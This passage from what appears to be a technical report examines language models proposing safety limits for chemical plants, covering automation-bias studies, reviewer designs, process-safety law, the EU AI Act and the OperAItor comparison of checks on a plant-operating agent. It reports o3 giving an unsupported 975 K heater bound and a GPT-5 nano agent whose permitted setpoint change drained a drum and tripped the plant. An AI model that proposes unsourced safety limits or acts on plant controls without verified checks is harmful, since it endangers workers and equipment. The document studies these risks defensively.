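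In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both on a task that resembles estimating a bound. Twenty-eight pathology staff, just over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI system's estimate on the screen. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the others contained substantial errors.

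In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, AI assistance reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when there was no time pressure. But in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a person who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI figure, while 29 estimates moved from wrong to right. The study reports the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. The rate at which wrong AI figures overturned correct judgements must have been higher, because the 560 also include every case in which the AI was right or the person was wrong to begin with.

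They also fitted an equation to the final estimates. Leaving out its constant and error terms, it was

final estimate = 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate.

People gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 when they had ten seconds. More experienced staff relied on it somewhat less.

Suppose an engineer would have calculated 918 K for the heater but sees the model's figure of 975 K first and moves 44 percent of the way towards it. The result is 943 K, and the gas would leave the reactor at about 1,003 K, 25 K above its limit. This compromise has no basis. Splitting the difference is reasonable when two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, but a heat balance and a figure recalled from training data aren't equally good.

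Larger errors in the advice can do more harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers. A reviewer who sees sensible ranges for the flash drums could come to trust the model in the same way before reaching the heater.

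People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group. If the first group also scored 84.9 percent on its three unaltered cases, it scored about 62 percent on the altered ones.

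The closest evidence from engineering comes from software. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, a 2024 experiment with planted faults, 29 developers carried out 72 code reviews. Those who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89 percent of its points and looked mainly at the code it had flagged. They found more minor faults than developers working without AI, but did not find a larger number of serious ones. An engineer who receives four ranges from o3 could likewise examine all four carefully and never ask about the hydrogen ratio.

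People may still like reviews that begin with an AI's comments. Developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, preferred them, according to *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did work they would normally do, the effect was much weaker or absent. This is a fair objection to some of the older experiments, but the pathologists and physicians were also experts doing familiar work.

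Effort may explain part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Looking up a heater's data sheet also takes extra work. A review form that has a single button for "accept" but requires a written case for "reject" will encourage people to accept.

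### Comparing review designs

The simplest way to guard against anchoring is for engineers to write down their own number before they see the model's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which engaging with a task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort. An engineer who has written 918 K and then sees the model's 975 K has a 57 K difference to explain. A rough range would be enough if the engineer also wrote down the hazard that sets it.

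A medical trial gives less support to having reviewers answer before they see the AI's opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent after revising their answers. The difference was not statistically significant, although the group that saw the AI's opinion first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. Clinicians who used only conventional resources scored 75 percent.

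The AI alone scored at least 87 percent in that trial, so clinicians usually benefited from moving towards its answer. Review of a safety limit has to work when the model is wrong, and an average over all cases is weak evidence of how well it works in those cases. Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's analysis seemed to follow the clinician's answers when the prompt included them, even though the AI had been told to work independently. Engineers should therefore keep their estimates out of the prompt until the model has produced its own.

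Siddique uses equations to compare four ways of dividing hazard analysis between engineers and a model. In an example, Siddique assumes that an engineer alone finds 85 percent of the hazards and the model alone finds 65 percent.

| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| Model drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, model does clerical work | 84% |
| Three engineers and the model work independently | 88% |
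| Engineer analyses first, then the model looks for gaps | 90% |

Nobody measured these percentages. The first is low because Siddique assumes that an engineer who reads the draft under time pressure keeps only about a tenth of the normal ability to find hazards missing from it. By the same equation, an engineer who kept about two thirds of that ability would do as well reviewing the draft as working alone. Siddique states that the model would have to find 74 percent of the hazards for this arrangement to do no harm, but the paper's formula gives 84 percent.

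The top two results are too close to rank. Siddique's equation for independent work includes blind spots shared by the engineers and the model, but the equation for the engineer who goes first does not. If both equations left them out, independent work would find more than 99 percent.

Another design shows the engineer the bound and its basis. This makes checking quicker, but only if the basis is something the engineer can open, such as a data sheet or a calculation. A fluent explanation may do harm, since experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* found that explanations can raise reliance whether or not the AI is right. The same paper describes 22 professional analysts who first checked what the AI had done and asked whether the results made sense only after something looked odd. A reviewer who works this way might never ask whether a plausible limit of 975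 K makes sense, so the reviewer should do the heat balance even when the number looks normal.

Labels such as "validated" can mislead in the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites work in which language models reviewed code. Removing misleading labels restored the models' ability to find faults, but warning them about the labels did not. People may respond differently, but hiding such a label until the reviewer has decided does no harm.

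A second engineer should check any limit that protects people or equipment, without seeing the first engineer's notes or conclusion. Ideally, each reviewer estimates the limit before looking at the model's bound and its sources, then explains any difference in writing. One reviewer is enough for an early design study, and might follow these steps only for the active bounds.

### How many wrong bounds get through

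Suppose a model proposes twenty bounds and two of them are wrong. If a reviewer has an 80 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching both is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, or 64 percent.

If a second reviewer is equally good and fully independent, the chance that both reviewers miss a given wrong bound is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance of catching both wrong bounds is then 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent.

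Real reviewers are seldom fully independent. They may have trained at the same company, taken the heat of reaction from the same paper or seen the model's number before they started. Let *s* be the share of wrong bounds that such a common assumption hides from everyone. If each reviewer still catches 80 percent overall, the chance that at least one of the two catches a given wrong bound is

*c* = (1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − 0.8/(1 − *s*))²],

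and the chance of catching both wrong bounds is *c*².

| Share of wrong bounds hidden from everyone | Two reviewers catch both | Best possible with any number of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% | 86% | 90% |
| 10% | 79% | 81% |
| 20% | 64% | 64% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing. At 10 percent, a third or fourth reviewer could add only two points, so the plant would gain more by giving the second reviewer different data to start from. For example, one engineer could work from published heats of formation and the other from temperatures measured in the plant.

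Reviewers also reject correct bounds. If each reviewer rejects 10 percent of the 18 correct bounds, one reviewer raises about two false alarms, and two independent reviewers together raise between three and four. Somebody then has to resolve about five disputed bounds to find the two that are wrong. Under time pressure, that person is tempted to accept the model's number.

The 80 percent figure is a guess until somebody measures it. One way to do so is to plant known errors in a practice list and count how many the reviewers find. The errors should resemble real ones, such as a reactor outlet limit applied to the inlet, a maximum entered as a minimum, or a pressure in psia entered as psig. Someone other than the reviewers should keep the answer key, and the practice list must never enter the plant's files.

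A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent, which puts the chance of catching both wrong bounds between 32 and 89 percent. The estimate may also be too high. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that planted errors can overstate detection, and people tend to miss more faults when faults are rare. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct bounds in a row may not check the next one carefully.

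The paper also gives a rule for deciding when to stop reviewing. If the acceptable error rate is *q*, engineers can stop reviewing a kind of task only after about 3/*q* checks without an error. For a rate of one in a hundred, that means 300 bounds that engineers have checked and found correct. Few plants will have that many for one kind of limit, and one error in a hundred is probably too many for a limit that protects people.

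### Operators' review at Evonik

According to Chemical Processing, Evonik Oxeno, the C4 chemicals business of the German company Evonik, announced in November 2026 that it had introduced AI-based process models at its sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. The models recommend operating conditions within seconds when the feed or other conditions change. Under the published method, operators review each recommendation before adjusting the plant.

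These are what Evonik calls gray-box models, not language models. They combine AI with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates, and they draw on more than a million simulations that the company had already run. A reviewer can therefore check whether current conditions lie within the range of those simulations, but couldn't do the same for o3's figure of 975 K.

In late 2024, operators of a column that separates 1-butene received a dashboard based on the models. Average daily steam use then fell by 6 percent, and the product stayed within its specifications. This is good evidence that the recommendations are useful, but weaker evidence that the operators' review works, because steam use would fall just as much if the recommendations were good and operators accepted them all without checking them. A log of rejected recommendations, with the reasons and what happened next, would show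 whether operators catch bad ones.

In April, GlobeNewswire's *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (2026) announced a separate trial of models built from plant data, to test whether such decision support can help Evonik's teams. Evonik is also developing a way to send the models' results automatically to the control systems at its C4 plants. If operators no longer review each change, engineers will have to do more beforehand to check the limits within which the models may act.

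### Who will be able to review

Supporters expect these tools to help people do engineering analysis when they lack specialist training or can't easily consult a specialist. Liang and colleagues designed their simulation agent partly for novices. Schweidtmann reports prototypes that perform HAZOP-style reasoning on digital plant drawings, and expects the recorded discussion between agents to let engineers follow each step. He calls the prototypes "early, experimental and imperfect". A small company without a reaction-hazard specialist may benefit most, since a list of possible side reactions could prompt it to get laboratory tests before its first full-sized batch.

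Halse, in instrumentation.co.za, worries about the people who review the output. By 2026, many of the operators who knew their plants in detail had retired, and those who remain have less experience and more production pressure. Halse warns that this can lead to "cognitive surrender", in which engineers and operators let a tool do their critical thinking because its output is polished and time is short. Halse still recommends using AI, and suggests asking it to list every assumption in its answer and its three biggest weaknesses. That request might have revealed o3's assumption that the reactor contained a catalyst. The reply would still need checking, since it comes from the same model.

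There is less evidence on whether people lose skill by using AI. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a small set of preliminary interviews, most participants did not fear losing their clinical autonomy, but loss of skill came up as a possible risk. The paper cites a review suggesting that growing reliance on such systems could gradually leave physicians with fewer chances to practise. In process safety, *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) argues that AI should strengthen expert-led hazard analysis, not replace experts' judgement, advice that depends on having enough experts.

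Both sides are probably right about novices. They gain the most from a tool that supplies knowledge they lack, but in the mammogram experiment the least experienced readers were also the worst at resisting wrong suggestions. A plant can let junior engineers use a model but require them to estimate each important limit first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who followed the instruction to answer first took about a minute and a half longer per case. A heat balance takes longer than that, but a junior engineer who does one every week will be better prepared to review a proposed limit like 975 K after the senior engineers have left.

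## Approving a bound and answering for it

A reviewer can recommend a bound, but someone with the authority to approve it must do so in writing before a plant relies on it, and must answer for it afterwards. Process-safety law regulates what the site must know and record before using a limit, so the same requirements apply whether an engineer calculated the limit or a language model proposed it.

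### What the US rule requires

The main US rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It applies to processes that involve a listed chemical above a threshold quantity, and to sites that have, in one place, at least 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) of flammable gas or of liquid with a flash point below 100 °F (38 °C).

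Hydrogen, toluene and benzene all count under the rule. The complete hydrodealkylation plant that Aráujo and colleagues modelled takes in 10,000 pounds of toluene about every 22 minutes, so the rule would almost certainly cover it. The small process in the o3 study needs nearly two days to take in that much. Whether the rule covered it would depend on how much its vessels and pipes held, since toluene in an ordinary unpressurised storage tank does not count.

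Some dangerous processes fall outside the rule because its scope depends on which chemicals are present, not on how violently they might react. For instance, the sugar that decomposed in the Louisville reactor would not by itself bring a process under the rule. Employers running these processes still have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, but they don't have to follow the rule's specific steps.

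For a covered process, the employer must:

1. write down safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of going outside them
2. have a team analyse the hazards, using a HAZOP or another suitable method
3. put the operating limits into the procedures, with the consequences of a deviation and the steps that correct it
4. train operators in the procedures, and repeat the training at least every three years
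5. manage later changes through a written procedure.

The employer has to complete the written information before the hazard analysis starts, so if somebody has filled a blank with a model's 975 K, the HAZOP team will receive that number as established information.

Employers must record the design basis of a relief system, but the eCFR does not require them to record the basis for a temperature limit. A plant could therefore list 975 K as its limit without any basis and arguably comply. The duty to evaluate deviations is harder to meet with an unsupported number, because someone has to write down what happens above 975 K. The heat balance described earlier shows that the reactor outlet would be too hot before the gas reached that temperature.

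The hazard analysis team needs expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee with experience of the process being analyzed, and one must know the analysis method. A language model can't fill either role, but the rule doesn't prevent the team from using one. The employer must also consult employees about the analysis and give them access to it, so an operator who doubts a limit can ask to see where it came from.

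A team must update the analysis at least every five years, but suppliers replace language models much more often. A site that waited for the review could go through several models before anyone reconsidered the limits those models had proposed.

Guidance from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, adds to the confusion over "safe limit". It refers to limits "beyond which would be considered upset conditions", which on the imaginary heater could mean 900 K or 925 K. Whoever approves a limit therefore has to state which kind it is, especially since, according to Chemical Processing, many processes have no buffer above the safe limit.

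### Management of change

Safe limits are part of the written information about a process's technology, so raising one is a change the employer has to manage. Moving a set point within approved limits normally doesn't require this. The rule lists five matters the employer must address before any such change. The table applies them to an invented case, in which an agent advises the operators of a running hydrodealkylation plant to raise the heater's maximum from 900 K to 930 K.

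| Matter to address | What the file should contain |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | A test or calculation. Here the heat balance puts the reactor outlet at about 990 K, above its 978 K limit, so the proposal fails |
| Effect on safety and health | What happens if the sensor reads low, the compressor stops or the alarm comes late |
| Operating procedures | The new normal range, alarm settings and operator actions |
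| Time period | Permanent, or a trial with an end date |
| Authorisation | The people who may approve a change of this kind |

A language model could write a plausible entry for every row in a few seconds. The rule requires the employer to address each matter but sets no standard of evidence, so a site should add one to its own procedure. At a minimum, the procedure should require some evidence for each limit that does not come from the system that proposed it.

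If the site approves a change, it must tell the affected employees and contractors and train them before the changed part of the process starts up. It must also update the written limits and procedures. A plant modification significant enough to change the written safety information also needs a safety review before start-up.

CISA and its partner agencies suggest feeding the recommendations of advisory AI systems into a plant's existing change process. That works for a proposal to raise a limit, but not for a system like Evonik's, which recommends new operating conditions within seconds, faster than any committee could review them. It is more practical to put the whole permitted range through management of change once and let the software choose within it. The range then needs more scrutiny than a single recommendation would, because an optimizer will tend to end up at the edge of the range.

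The rule's drafters did not address replacing a language model. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. A new pump built to the same specification as the old one qualifies. A new version of a language model could qualify only if somebody had written a specification for the old one, such as a set of test questions with acceptable answers, and had tested the new version against it. Otherwise, a site should treat the new model as a change wherever operators or engineers rely on its output.

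### Seveso III and the British regulator

In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) applies to sites holding dangerous substances above set quantities. For flammable liquids that a process keeps above their boiling point, the threshold is 10 tonnes, and stricter duties apply from 50 tonnes. The small process in the o3 study takes in about 2.4 tonnes of toluene a day and would probably stay below the threshold unless the site held other dangerous substances.

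The operator of a site covered by the directive must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and be able to prove this to the authorities. The operator needs a written prevention policy and a management system that covers safe operation and the planning of modifications. For a site above the higher threshold, the operator must also produce a safety report setting out accident scenarios and the technical parameters that keep the plant safe. If a modification could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must review these documents and inform the authority beforehand. The directive does not mention AI, and the same duties apply to a new temperature limit whether an engineer or a language model proposed it.

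Britain has kept similar duties in its own regulations on major accident hazards. HSE, the safety regulator, published its position on AI in January 2026, according to HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Most of the law HSE enforces comes from a 1974 act that sets goals without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies regardless of the technology. HSE states that the law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, with controls to reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable".

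Assessing an AI-proposed bound means assessing how the site uses the model as well as the number, because a system that returns a correct limit of 910 K could return 975 K next time. HSE plans new guidance on how the law applies to AI as part of its 2026/27 work. It has also studied AI in process safety, and it plans research on how handing over mental work to AI affects people's performance in major-hazard industries.

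### When a bound becomes a trip point

A trip point belongs to a safety instrumented system. The usual standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, and slides from an International Society of Automation event (ISA, 2024) summarise its approach. A hazard and risk analysis determines the integrity level that each safety function, such as cutting the heater's fuel at 935 K, has to meet. The integrity level is a measure of how reliably the function works when needed.

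Under the standard, a team first assesses the hazard and decides how much protection the heater needs. It then writes a safety requirements specification, which includes the trip point, the measurement accuracy and the time within which the fuel must stop. A team that started with a language model's trip point and wrote the hazard assessment around it would be doing this work in the wrong order.

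IEC 61511 also requires competent people at every stage and limits what the safety system may share with the normal controls. At defined stages of the project, a functional safety assessment examines whether the system provides the required protection. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team. This person could ask why the heater trip is set at 935 K and reject "the model proposed it" as an answer. Changing the trip point later requires an analysis of the effects and another assessment.

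Regulators commonly treat IEC 61511 as good practice, although it isn't a law. In September 2025, EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, published the second edition of its guide to the standard, *Application of IEC 61511 to safety instrumented systems in the process industries*.

A trip prevents a sudden failure but does little to protect metal that weakens over years of running slightly too hot. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice API RP 584 covers this slower damage through integrity operating windows, the scheme of critical and standard limits described earlier. The scheme also includes informational limits, which a specialist tracks over time and which don't require an immediate response from operators. Under the practice, a team that includes a corrosion specialist should document each limit and the response to exceeding it. A heater could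 therefore have a limit of 900 K for continuous operation and a higher limit for a few hours a year, with someone counting the hours.

API RP 584 is voluntary, but the US rule requires employers to document that their equipment complies with recognised good engineering practice. A refinery that ignored a well-known practice might therefore have to defend its alternative.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

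The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. A language model that proposes bounds for a chemical plant will usually fall outside that class, but an industrial system could enter it in two ways.

One way an AI tool can fall into the AI Act's high-risk class is through its use in critical infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, a law firm's copy of part of the act, lists digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not chemical manufacture. *Critical Infrastructure*, from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives several examples that treat advisory tools as outside the high-risk class, even on an electricity grid.

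The desk's examples are not easy to apply. Its high-risk examples include a system that detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions about critical functions, including shutdown, but it excludes a system that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check. A company running an advisory tool could probably find an example to support either classification.

An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by the product laws listed in the act, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The list, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, includes the laws on pressure equipment and on equipment for explosive atmospheres, both of which are relevant to a plant that handles hot hydrogen. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a system outside the infrastructure list may still qualify in this way.

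*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for optimization or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

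The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help with borderline cases. They count wrong outputs as a kind of failure, and they cover systems sold separately as an add-on or remote service. For example, a program that optimizes combustion in a household gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though saving gas is not a safety function. The table applies the same reasoning to the heater.

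| Use of the AI system | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Proposes a search bound in a design study | Not a safety component |
| Proposes a trip point that engineers then establish independently | Not expressly covered; the model is not part of the finished trip |
| Adjusts the burners to save fuel | Safety component if a failure could cause a fire or explosion |
| Predicts runaway pressure and shuts the heater down | Safety component |

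The last two uses are high-risk only if the AI system is part of a regulated product and that product needs third-party assessment. The Commission interprets this condition broadly, so the system is still high-risk if the manufacturer is allowed to assess its own product only because it has followed official standards.

These guidelines are a draft and don't bind anyone. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission had scheduled the final version for the end of 2026. Even for systems that clearly qualify as high-risk, the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for products. Separate requirements for machinery, which could include the plant's recycle compressor, should also apply by August 2028.

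In the meantime, a chemical company using AI has one lighter duty, which is to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking account of what they know and how they use it. The law does not require any particular level of understanding. For engineers who review bounds, an hour spent finding planted errors in a list of limits would be better training than a general course on chatbots.

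### Standards and guidance for AI in plants

International standards bodies are working to connect AI with functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as trips. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection for AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design or develop a safety function. Using a language model to propose a trip point falls into the third category. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements that an auditor could check.

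A successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, it covers AI used to design, develop and verify safety functions. It is for use alongside existing functional safety standards and would not replace IEC 61511. Progress has been slow. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

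Engineers could fairly easily meet a requirement to verify a trip point when AI only proposes the number, because they can test the number without understanding the model. Verification is much harder when the model itself operates the trip. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) describes how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems as an open question.

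The joint government guidance of December 2025 is more direct than the trade press summary mentioned earlier. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control environments, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They do not define a safety decision. A model that proposes 975 K to an engineer who can calculate a better number is probably not making one. But if the engineer approves whatever appears on the screen, the model has in effect made the decision.

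The guidance is voluntary, and its publishers acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly concern ordinary computer systems rather than industrial plants. None of the rules and standards above specifically covers using a language model in an office to propose an operating limit, with engineers doing the rest. Until one does, ordinary process-safety duties apply, and the site has to decide how to record the model's role.

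### Who is answerable

**The site operator.** The US rule places its duties on the employer, and Seveso III places them on the operator. HSE works from the principle that those who create a risk are best placed to control it. CISA and its partners state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." A company cannot pass its duties to a software supplier by buying an agent, any more than it could by hiring a consultant.

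An engineer who signs a limit vouches for the work behind it. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. The society's ethics board has applied this to AI, accepting it as a tool but expecting the responsible engineer to check its output thoroughly. An engineer meets that standard by repeating the heat balance and signing for 910 K, but not by signing for 975 K because five runs averaged to it, even if the prompt was carefully written.

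The signature may carry less legal weight than it seems to. Many US states do not require a licence for engineers who work on their employer's plant, so the person approving a heater limit may have no licence to revoke. The site therefore has to define in its own procedure what the signature means.

A software supplier's obligations depend largely on the contract, and the terms for general-purpose models commonly limit liability. The AI Act can also move responsibility towards the site, because a company that turns a general model into a high-risk system, for example by connecting it to a shutdown function, may become the system's legal provider. Under the amended act, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A supplier is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that its system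 is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a site should read the terms before it starts building.

The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They let injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product. A burned operator might have a claim against the software company, but the plant could not use these rules to recover the cost of its damaged heater.

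Contracts can fill some of the gaps. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and that operators control when AI features are switched on or off. For a site that uses a model to propose bounds, the most useful addition would be advance notice of any change to the model.

### An approval record for the heater

The record below is for an imaginary company that has repeated the o3 study and wants to use a maximum heater temperature in an early design. The dates are also invented, but the temperatures come from the calculations and sources described earlier.

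| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable | Temperature of the gas leaving the heater, at the reactor inlet |
| Value | At most 910 K |
| Kind of limit | Search bound; not a safe operating limit, alarm setting, trip point or design limit |
| Hazard considered | Reactor outlet above 978 K |
| Basis | Published outlet limit of 978 K, minus a calculated rise of nearly 70 K at 90 percent conversion; grade C |
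| Model's proposal | 975.2 K, the average of five runs of OpenAI's o3; rejected. The five upper bounds ranged from 950 to 1,023 K and are attached |
| Model and prompt version | Exact o3 version and run dates attached; prompt version 1, attached in full. Known faults: two conflicting pressure limits and no mention of a catalyst |
| Tests passed | Heat balance at 75 and 90 percent conversion |
| Tests failed | Recycle compressor stopped: outlet at about 1,040 K. Heater 33 K too hot: outlet above 1,000 K |
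| Not tested | Temperature and life of the tube metal; no data sheet exists |
| Reviewers | Process engineer; reaction-hazard specialist, who repeated the calculation before seeing the model's figure |
| Approved by | Lead process engineer, 1 December 2026 |
| Permitted use | Optimizer range in the concept study only |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or when the heater's data sheet arrives, if sooner |

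The approved value is lower than the earlier 918 K because it allows for a higher conversion. This leaves the optimizer a range of only 16 K above the minimum inlet temperature. A project manager who complains can see from the record which assumptions to challenge.

The failed tests don't prevent approval for a concept study, where nobody can get hurt, but they rule out using 910 K on a real plant without further protection. If the record contained only the tests that passed, an engineer who found it two years later might assume 910 K was ready for an operator's screen.

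It also keeps the model's rejected answer. If 975 K turns up later in a data sheet or another model's output, anyone who searches the files can see that somebody has already examined and rejected it, and why. The CISA guidance recommends logging AI activity under an identity separate from those of users and other machines, which makes such a search easier.

Some changes should reopen the approval before it expires.

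| Change | What to do again |
|---|---|
| Feed composition, purge, hydrogen ratio or conversion | Heat balance |
| Adding or replacing a catalyst | Search for inlet and outlet limits that suit it |
| Arrival of the heater's or reactor's data sheet | Materials engineer's review; the metal may need a lower limit |
| Optimizer's answer lies on 910 K | Check the published outlet limit, then move the bound and rerun |
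| Use in a data sheet, operator's screen or control system | The whole approval, for the new use |
| New language model, prompt or document collection | Repeat the five runs and explain any important difference |

Changing the language model is fairly easy here because the 910 K bound no longer depends on o3. If the new model proposes 960 K without a source, the heat balance still supports 910 K, and the engineer can note the result and close the question. A proposal of 890 K with a warning about a particular catalyst would deserve investigation. If only the model's answer supports a bound, its approval should end when the model changes.

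Suppliers can also update a model without changing the name that users see. The site should record the date of each run and, if the supplier discloses it, the exact model version. If the supplier doesn't disclose the version, having the approval expire soon is the only dependable way to make someone check the bound again.

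## Checks and protective layers during operation

An approval covers one variable under stated conditions, but an agent on a running plant keeps changing setpoints (the target values the control system tries to hold) while those conditions shift. Suppose a hydrodealkylation plant has approved heater temperatures of 894 to 910 K for normal operation, and an agent requests 905 K. That setpoint is safe while the recycle compressor runs, but the earlier heat balance showed that it is far too hot if the compressor stops and the feeds continue. A check that only compares 905 K with the approved range would pass it in both cases.

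Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, compared five ways of checking an agent's actions on a simulated plant. They warn that keeping setpoints within the permitted ranges doesn't guarantee a safe result, and one of their cases shows why.

### A permitted change that emptied a drum

The case concerns a reflux drum, which collects condensed vapour from the top of a distillation column. Pumps return some of the liquid to the column as reflux and send the rest out as product. Ten minutes into the simulation, the drum began to leak 100 kmol an hour. Without an agent, its contents fell to the trip point of 10.59 kmol at about 46 minutes, and the plant stopped.

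An agent running on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, responded to the leak by lowering the drum's level setpoint. The permitted range was 16 to 40 kmol, so every permitted setpoint was above the trip point. But the lower setpoint made the level controller draw more product from a drum that was already draining, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes.

A material balance roughly explains why the change did so much damage. Product normally leaves the drum at 73.2 kmol an hour. If the controller shuts off that flow and nothing else changes, the drum still loses about 27 kmol an hour, or 16 kmol in the 36 minutes between the start of the leak and the trip. With product flowing at its normal rate, the drum loses the same 16 kmol in about ten minutes, compared with the 13 minutes that the agent's plant lasted.

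When a digital twin checked the proposals, the plant instead ran with less feed and a higher temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the need for reflux. The drum then held enough liquid until the leak ended.

### The simulated plant and its agent

The OperAItor plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, then purifies the acetone in a ten-tray column. It makes about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. The plant has eight controllers, 22 alarms, five pumps that each have a spare, and 11 protective functions. Six of these functions stop the plant, including one that does so when the column pressure reaches 1.35 bar. The normal pressure is 1.0 bar.

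The agent works above the controllers, in six steps:

1. A statistical monitor compares 42 measurements and controller outputs with normal operation and looks for a lasting deviation.
2. A diagnosis step ranks the likely faults.
3. Software searches a database of the plant's equipment for related spare pumps, limits and possible actions.
4. The language model proposes up to three commands. It can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing.
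5. Ordinary software rejects commands that don't exist or that fall outside their permitted range.
6. The check under test accepts or rejects the proposal. The agent can make up to four proposals per decision.

Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 fault scenarios, ten with a single fault and ten with two or three. The faults include failed pumps, a heater stuck on high, a pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low, and a loss of cooling in the condenser. A rule-based diagnosis ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20, so the checks often had to evaluate an action based on a wrong diagnosis.

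The four models were GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B (the last three have 8, 7 and 3 billion parameters). All four decided once when a fault appeared, and again only if a serious new alarm sounded or another pump failed. GPT-5 nano also ran with a second timing, which let it decide every five minutes while the monitor detected the fault. Five checks, 20 scenarios and five combinations of model and timing make 500 runs.

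### Five ways to check an action

In the unchecked runs, the plant received the first proposal that passed step 5.

The language-model judge is a second call to the same model. It takes the proposal, the plant's readings and the suspected fault, and checks whether the action addresses the fault, pushes the plant in the right direction and is proportionate. It doesn't calculate how the plant will respond, and it may repeat any misunderstanding that led to the proposal.

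The digital twin does calculate the response:

1. It copies the plant's current state, including any active faults.
2. It simulates the next 30 minutes with the proposed action, and again with no action.
3. It accepts the proposal if the plant recovers for at least two minutes without crossing a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm.
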